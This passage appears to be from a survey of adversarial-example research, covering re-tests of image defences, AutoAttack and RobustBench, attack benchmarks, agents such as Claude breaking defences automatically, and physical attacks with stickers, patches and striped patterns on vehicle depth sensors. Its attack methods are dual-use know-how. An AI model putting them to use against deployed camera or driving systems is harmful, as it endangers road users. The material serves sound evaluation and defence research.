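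A poor objective can also waste the attacker's budget. One defence uses a separate detector for each class, and its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier chooses. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and lowered accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version of the defence. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about one more point. They think the defence's true robustness is probably not much lower, because it is simple and shows no sign of obfuscated gradients.

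Several defences weakened adversarial training when combined with it, as thermometer encoding had. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. When it was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 50% to 32% under BPDA with EOT, while adversarial training alone gives the same network more than 40%. In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its largest values to make the gradients useless. The accuracy of its adversarially trained version fell from 50.0% to 0.16% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of the attack.

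### Nine defences that adapt to each image, 2022

Some defences run an optimisation for every image, adjusting either the image or the network before giving an answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found all nine less robust than claimed. The table shows seven of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "network alone" column gives the accuracy of the same network without the optimisation, and the last column shows how many times longer each answer takes with it.

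| Defence | Claimed | Re-test | Network alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, which adds a stabilising layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense, which raises the loss for all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries, which raise confidence in the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification by self-supervision | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| AID-Purifier, which uses a detector to clean the image | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
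| Reversal by contrastive learning | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP, which uses a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four defences scored lower than the network they were supposed to protect. Most of the tests used only 1,000 images, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that a defence did harm, but it also provides no evidence of the claimed benefit.

Several teams misused AutoAttack by running it on the network alone and then giving the resulting images to the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so when the network was already robust, most of these images were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy on them was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead used images altered to raise the network's loss as far as possible, whether or not they fooled that network.

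The anti-adversary defence changes an image to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts. This cannot correct a wrong label, but it flattens the loss and hinders attacks that use gradients or scores. An attack that used only predicted labels lowered accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

ADP failed for the opposite reason to thermometer encoding. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, which approximates gradients, even though every step of the defence was differentiable and the real gradient worked better. Croce and colleagues used the real gradient, averaged over 200 random draws at each step, and reduced accuracy to 33.7% in ten steps.

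### Purification with diffusion models

ADP was an early form of purification, which uses a generative model to remove the perturbation before an ordinary network classifies the image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* with a method called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the attacked image x:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η, where η ~ N(0, I)

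The defence adds noise to the image, with a smaller α meaning more noise, and a diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, so enough noise will drown out the perturbation. Too much noise also destroys what the picture shows, so α must be chosen to balance the two effects.

DiffPure does not require adversarial training and is not specific to one kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT, and 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, trained without extra data, had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, using another design, DiffPure had 40.93% robust accuracy and the best comparable adversarially trained network had 37.89%. Attacks on DiffPure took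 so much computation that the tests used only 512 images.

Nie and colleagues had tried to test their defence properly. Ordinary backpropagation takes too much memory because it stores every denoising step, so they used the adjoint method instead. This method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs a fixed amount of memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

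In one comparison, they removed the randomness from the denoising steps. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence more robust, although the randomness could also have made the attack less effective.

Lee and Kim (2023) re-tested DiffPure in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They replaced the long denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Ordinary backpropagation through this shorter process fits in memory, and they used the resulting gradient to attack the full defence. The table shows how much DiffPure's measured accuracy at 8/255 depended on the attack.

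| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradient | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, gradient of the shorter process | 46.84% |

The lowest figure is far below the 65.24% that DiffPure had seemed to beat. Another diffusion defence, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Lee and Kim measured 33.48% for ADP, almost the same as Croce and colleagues found.

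DiffPure's result for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 held up much better. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% accuracy under attack with the same network design, and Lee and Kim's strongest attack left accuracy at 79.45%. The newer figure is still only an upper limit, but purification may protect better against some kinds of perturbation than others.

Lee and Kim also proposed a version of purification that purifies the image several times with gradually changing amounts of noise, and reported better robustness under their own test. Later in 2023, *DiffAttack* presented another attack designed for diffusion defences, and attributed the failure of earlier automated attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

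### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. For each resolution, it shrinks the image, adds noise, enlarges it to full size and adds noise again. The published code also randomly changes position, contrast and colour. The network receives all the copies together, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each produce a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax combines these sets and is meant to be harder to manipulate than a plain average.

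The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence is designed so that a perturbation would have to work at every resolution and in many layers at once. The same features make it hard to test, because its noise changes the gradient on every query and a gradient attack must also work through CrossMax. Three months after the defence was proposed, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested it with established adaptive techniques and found it far less robust than claimed.

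Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial vision-language models with ordinary PGD in 2026, and they still describe visual robustness as largely unsolved. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that twelve defences for language models also fail under adaptive testing.

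## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and automated testing

Attacks designed for a single defence take a lot of expert time, and their results are hard to compare because each defence faces a different attack. Many published evaluations also failed because of ordinary problems such as a badly chosen step size. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* proposes it as the minimum test for a new defence and does not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

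### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps of 2ε and shortens them when progress slows. Each update is

z = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵗ⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) )

where η is the step size. The top line is an ordinary PGD step. The bottom line goes three-quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

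Auto-PGD reviews the step size at checkpoints that get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves η at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

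For example, there are 19 steps between the checkpoints at 22 and 41, so at least 15 of them must raise the loss for the step size to avoid being halved. After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Of 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 when the attacks used cross-entropy as their loss and on 37 when they used the logit gap.

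One version of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form, this is

DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises the logit gap from 3 to 300 but leaves this loss at −0.5. A network that merely inflates its logits, as defensive distillation did, therefore gains no protection.

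AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, with t as the target class:

−( Z_y − Z_t ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2 )

The targeted attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. On datasets other than MNIST, model accuracy was lower under the targeted attack than under the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, sometimes by 12 points.

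### Combining four attacks image by image

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It also tries nine target classes, because the untargeted form needs a gradient for every class at each step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. The other three attacks take 100 steps per run. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified.

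An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A fools it on 200 of these and attack B on 180, including 120 that A also fools it on. Robust accuracy is 60% under A alone and 62% under B alone. Together they fool the network on 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 images, which leaves 540, so robust accuracy is at most 54%. An attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image, so either result alone, or the average of the two, overstates robustness.

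The table shows how this worked on four CIFAR-10 networks. The budget was 8/255, except for k-winners-take-all, where it was 0.031. Every figure is the percentage of images still classified correctly.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
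| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Pang and colleagues, with a new training loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

FAB failed completely on k-winners-take-all, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely affected Pang and colleagues' network, although adversarial examples existed for every image. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks could have badly overestimated robustness.

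AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the designers' figure, which they had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Croce and Hein modified the suite for defences that use randomness. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the network. They dropped FAB because its adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. Accuracy under the modified suite was lower than reported in all nine tests, in one case 9.9% rather than 47.6%.

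Some parts of AutoAttack help on some networks but not on others. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) tested different combinations of its attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one adversarially trained network, the success rate was 28.6% with the cross-entropy attack alone and 32.2% with targeted Auto-PGD added. Adding FAB and Square Attack didn't raise the success rate further, but it increased the average number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. On a network with obfuscated gradients, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%, so leaving it out is safe only when the gradients are known not to be obfuscated.

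*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components, rather than relying on a fixed sequence.

### Sampling error

A robust accuracy measured on a sample of images also has a sampling error. If the measured share is p and the sample has n independent images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

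and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For p = 54%, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1.0 point with 10,000, the size of the full CIFAR-10 test set. The interval therefore runs from 50.9% to 57.1% in one case and from 53.0% to 55.0% in the other.

Testing two networks on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their robust accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 40 are robust only for network A and 20 only for network B. A leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With separate samples of 1,000 images and accuracies near 54%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points, more than twice the 2-point lead.

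Testing on more images reduces sampling error and narrows the confidence interval around the measured robust accuracy, but it doesn't correct for a weak attack. A better attack could still lower that accuracy by 20 points. Croce and Hein used full test sets except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

### What RobustBench fixes and what it leaves out

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, on fixed datasets with fixed budgets. Its maintainers run the test instead of relying on network designers' figures. A new entry requires a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which can stay private. Designers can temporarily list their own AutoAttack result without sharing the network, but the leaderboard marks it as unverified and the maintainers may remove it.

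Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence because they do not trust a standard test to measure them.

- **Zero gradients.** Some networks round their inputs or use other steps that make the gradient zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks then fail, gradient-free ones are usually weaker, and a smooth stand-in has to suit the particular defence.
- **Random forward passes.** If a network adds fresh noise to every input, the same image can get different labels, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition. Noise also makes gradients less reliable, and averaging them does not always solve the problem.
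- **Optimisation loops.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for every image before they classify it. Computing a gradient through all those steps is difficult or very expensive.

These rules also exclude some defences that may work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and provide certificates, as it does in randomized smoothing. They also say that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and that they will relax them if reliable standard tests become available. The restriction on gradients leaves borderline cases such as *MeanSparse*, whose networks are eligible because it blocks the gradient for only some values.

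AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even on eligible networks. On the k-winners-take-all defence, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than 10 points below the gradient attacks' result, which suggested that the gradients were unreliable. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They later added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points. Even 7.40% was probably too high, since the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues broke an adversarially trained version of the same defence almost completely.

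Outside researchers can submit results from other attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known score beside the AutoAttack score. For the leading adversarially trained networks of 2021, the two were nearly identical. For example, the designers of the top entry ran a stronger evaluation that lowered the network's score from 66.58% to 66.56%.

### Standard tests or tailored ones

RobustBench's maintainers argue on its website that tailored attacks are valuable but slow and impossible to standardise. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations, and Croce and colleagues report that it received too few to stay up to date. A fixed test also doesn't depend on how hard designers try to break their own work. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published advice on evaluation often made mistakes.

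One argument against relying on standard attacks is that they are suited to existing defences. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that a new defence may withstand an attack's default settings without being robust, so a test that ignores how the defence works has very limited value. Designers can also overfit their defences to a fixed public test, even unintentionally. RobustBench invites outside attacks partly for this reason.

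The results so far support using a standard test for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Many researchers have attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues for years. The best known attack beats the second best by only 0.03 points, and the second beats the third by 0.04, though this close agreement is not proof. A standard test is much less reliable for more complicated defences. Lee and Kim's attack, for example, lowered the accuracy of the diffusion defence DiffPure far below the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. RobustBench's restrictions would have excluded DiffPure because it is randomised, so this example supports both the restrictions and the need for tailored attacks on the defences they exclude.

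### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues also compiled a checklist from mistakes that had invalidated earlier evaluations. Its main items are these.

- State the threat model, and justify the choice of norm and budget.
- Attack the complete defence with an attack designed for it, and change the loss if necessary.
- Report clean accuracy. If the defence rejects suspicious images, also show how many ordinary images it rejects at different thresholds.
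- Plot the attack's success rate against the budget until it reaches 100%. If it levels off earlier, the attack is probably at fault, because a large enough budget allows any image at all.
- Double the number of steps and confirm that the success rate no longer rises.
- Use attacks that differ in kind, including one without gradients, one that sees only labels, and one that transfers from a similar network. Do not rely on the attack used in training.
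- Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. They should succeed less often than a gradient attack.
- Remove the defence's components one at a time, and check that the attack succeeds on a similar network without the defence.
- Combine results image by image, as AutoAttack does, instead of reporting the best average.
- Publish the code, the trained network and all attack settings.

Publishing the code also saves evaluators a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

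Several of these checks would have caught failures described earlier. For instance, doubling the steps would have lowered the measured accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network ensemble. But Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mechanically. They expected some useless defences to pass every item, and pointed out that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not meet them all. They also expected the common mistakes to change after 2019.

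### AttackBench: testing the attacks

A good evaluation protocol still depends on working attack software. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks and, after dropping some weak implementations, on four ImageNet networks.

Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and saved the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return the last one they tried even if they found a better one earlier. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε ran at different values of ε, within the same pass limit, to find the smallest value at which they succeeded.

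The comparison uses a score called optimality. For each attack, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against ε and measure the area A under the curve. They then construct a best combined attack by taking the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image, and call the area under its curve A*. With clean accuracy ρ and ε₀ as the budget at which the combined attack fools the network on every image, the score is

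optimality = ( ρ · ε₀ − A ) / ( ρ · ε₀ − A* )

Suppose a network labels five images correctly and the smallest known perturbations have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Then ρ = 1, ε₀ = 0.5 and A* = 0.3, the average length. Another attack finds perturbations of lengths 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The area is measured only up to ε₀, so the 0.6 counts as 0.5, and A = 0.34. The attack's optimality is (0.5 − 0.34)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 80%.

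An attack would score 100% if it matched the smallest perturbation found for every image, though a future attack might find smaller ones. None of the 102 implementations averaged 100% over the networks. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD came first with 97.6%, and the best implementation of plain PGD scored somewhat lower. The worst implementation of the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, even with a search over ε. All the top-ranked attacks changed their step size during the run. These results support changing the step size, as Auto-PGD does, and combining attacks.

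Versions of the same attack differed more than the rankings might suggest. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit, the AdvLib version scored 97% and the original scored 39.1%. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy.

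These differences come from default settings under a strict limit on computation, so the weaker versions do not necessarily contain errors. But Cinà and colleagues also found bugs. One version of DeepFool crashed on certain class labels, and an attack in another library crashed while projecting perturbations back into the permitted range. Some code computed the gradients of two logits separately when a single backward pass would have been enough. Anyone who runs an attack with default settings could therefore overestimate a network's robustness. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that this could undermine official approval of AI systems if regulators rely on such tests.

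### Language models as evaluators

Language-model agents could reduce the expert time that tailored attacks require. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break defences on their own. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the budget. It may use any method, and a program can check the result by running the defence on the returned images.

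In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected the defences. They started with 612,495 research papers and used automatic filters and manual checks to find 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had published code. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working and added 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to break defences.

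Their agent first gets the defence to classify an image, then makes the whole computation differentiable, checks the gradient with the fast gradient sign method, and finally builds an iterative attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy.

The table gives the published results, which come from models available by mid-2025. For the best ensemble, a defence counts as broken if any of several agents broke it.

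| Attacker | Real implementations broken | Simplified implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models, from Anthropic, did about equally well on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Results on simplified code were therefore a poor guide to performance on research code. The simplified defences use the same ideas as published ones, so the gap probably has more to do with the code than with the mathematics. In the earlier runs, half of the best agent's failures came in the first task, before it had attacked anything. Agents also struggled with old software, often calling functions that did not exist in the version they had to use.

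Stronger attacks might break some of the 63% of defences not counted in the 37% figure. Others may be robust enough to stay above the threshold, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack would not count as breaking it. The scores could also be too high if a model had seen published attacks on some of these defences during training. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this by giving agents the relevant attack papers, and success rates hardly improved. This result may not hold for models more capable than those they tested.

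In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents went beyond applying known attacks and developed new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that such automated attack research should be the minimum standard for testing defences.

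## Physical attacks and the limits of norm-bounded tests

The attacks described so far change pixel values directly. An attacker targeting a camera-based system can usually change only the scene in front of the camera, and the change has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether digital perturbations still fool a network after the images are printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. A program then cropped each picture from the photograph and gave it to the network. The table shows the network's accuracy on about 100 randomly chosen images per attack, with a perturbation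 budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The iterative attack that was most effective on digital images was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Smaller perturbations also survived less often. Printing and photography restored the correct label on 12.5% of the images that the fast gradient sign method had successfully attacked with a perturbation size of 16/255, and on 61.1% with a size of 2/255.

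They also simulated individual changes on a computer. Changing brightness or contrast restored the correct label on fewer than 5% of images from the first two attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it on up to 80% or 90% of images from the repeated-step attacks.

An attacker can account for the printer and camera when computing a perturbation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and found that printing destroyed ordinary perturbations, including those from the fast gradient sign method. When the attack instead computed its loss from the network's predictions on photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, although the same images worked poorly when given to the network as digital files.

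### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for a real stop sign. Slightly simplified, their objective was

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + E[ L(x + T(M·δ), y*) ] + N

The mask M limits the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalises large changes. E averages over photographs x of the sign from different distances and angles, with further synthetic changes, so the objective is a form of expectation over transformation. T moves and rotates the stickers to match each photograph, y* is the label the attacker wants, and N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

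Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small networks they had built, so they had full access to the weights. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign with 91% accuracy. The other had learned German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and was 95.7% accurate. In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60° to one side. In the moving tests, they filmed the sign while driving straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the network classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the network gave the speed-limit label the researchers had chosen.

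| Change to the sign | Network | Stationary | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster with subtle changes | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The effects of distance and angle varied between attacks. The graffiti stickers worked from every position at least 15 feet away but failed from four of the five positions at 5 feet. On the German-sign network, the abstract stickers worked from all seven head-on positions and failed only from three positions at angles of 15° or 45°. In a separate test, a sticker made Inception v3 label a coffee mug a cash machine in 71.4% of photographs and failed only at distances of 24 inches or more. The experiments covered indoor and outdoor light but did not control it,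 so they cannot isolate its effect.

The researchers had cropped every sign by hand. When a program cropped the images less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the US-sign network and 60% on the other. They still caused a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

### Printed patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene, without knowing what else the camera will see. They chose the patch p to

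maximise E[ log P( y* | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

where A rotates and resizes the patch by t and pastes it onto image x at location l. The average covers random images, locations and transformations. A patch can change a pixel by its full range, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but it covers only part of the image.

In the main demonstration, the ImageNet classifier VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also tested digital patches of various sizes on 400 random images per size, and the patches worked far better than a pasted picture of a real toaster. They argue that the patches work because a classifier, which has to give one label to a scene with several objects, learns to label the most conspicuous one.

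The printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture, and its designers advised keeping it within 20° of upright. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that, when the viewpoint changes, flat patches fail to fool systems that judge distance from a single camera. The attack it describes instead covers a vehicle in a three-dimensional texture, optimised to work in rain and fog as well.

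### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures the shift d between its positions. If B is the distance between the cameras and f is their focal length in pixels, the distance to the point is

Z = f · B / d

To find d, the software looks for the shift with the lowest matching cost C(x, d), which measures how different the two image regions look. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a pattern that repeats every s pixels has several almost equally good matches:

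C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match nearly as well, and would place the object at 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's team, with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a following vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern can cause this error, and so can ordinary objects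 such as a striped fence, without any attacker.

Rampazzi's team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, the software detects repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match, while the AI models themselves had to be changed. The team tested its approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site. The University of Florida announcement gives no success rates, distances or lighting conditions, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

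Repetition alone does not always work. In one test in *DepthVanish*, an object 7 metres away with a simple repeated patch on it was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches for more effective combinations of visual patterns. In its physical tests, a ground vehicle drove towards printed patches and stopped 2 metres away, collecting about 144 image pairs per test. Even in low light, its patches caused an error rate above 0.4 on a standard measure of wrong matches, while the rate for patches optimised pixel by pixel stayed near 0.

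An attacker may also interfere with the camera itself. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratched glass cover over one camera in a stereo pair changed the combined distance estimate, although the other camera had a clear view.

### Tests on whole driving systems

A car needs a detector to find signs in a wide scene before it can classify them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers Eykholt and colleagues had used to fool a classifier did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt's group soon adapted its method and fooled one of those detectors, YOLO.

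The vehicle may also combine several frames before it acts. If it takes a majority vote over five frames, and each frame is fooled independently, an attack that fools 84.8% of frames succeeds about 97% of the time, and one that fools 30% succeeds about 16% of the time. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how the success rate per frame can understate or overstate the danger.

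A test of the whole vehicle has to measure whether it brakes, stops or collides. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* found 21 highly relevant papers that assess attacks by system-level failures like these. The Florida experiment comes closer to a whole-vehicle test than the stop-sign tests do, because its distance error was large enough to trigger braking.

### Whether attackers need changes to be small

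Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers want to watch anyway. A spammer can write a message from scratch, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Even for the stop sign, knocking it over or covering it with a bag is easier than designing stickers, and a self-driving car must cope with missing signs in any case.

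In a "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified images until the network misclassifies one. Defences that reduce accuracy on unmodified images, as adversarial training does, make this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget. They left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone but changed the rest of the background freely. People could still read the digits, but the network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the network, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the network.

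Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, finds that researchers choose norms more by convention than by analyzing threats. Older security research mostly used the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, while image research uses ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of its argument. Ordinary test images do not represent the conditions a deployed system will face, and an error that an attacker can easily find and repeat matters more than a rare one. He proposed weighting clean and robust accuracy by how often attacks are expected. With the accuracies Mądry and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, their wide adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one only if more than about 16% of inputs are attacks. This calculation assumes that every attacker uses PGD and stays within 8/255.

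### Whether attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics, which is why companies have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples or gradient computation.

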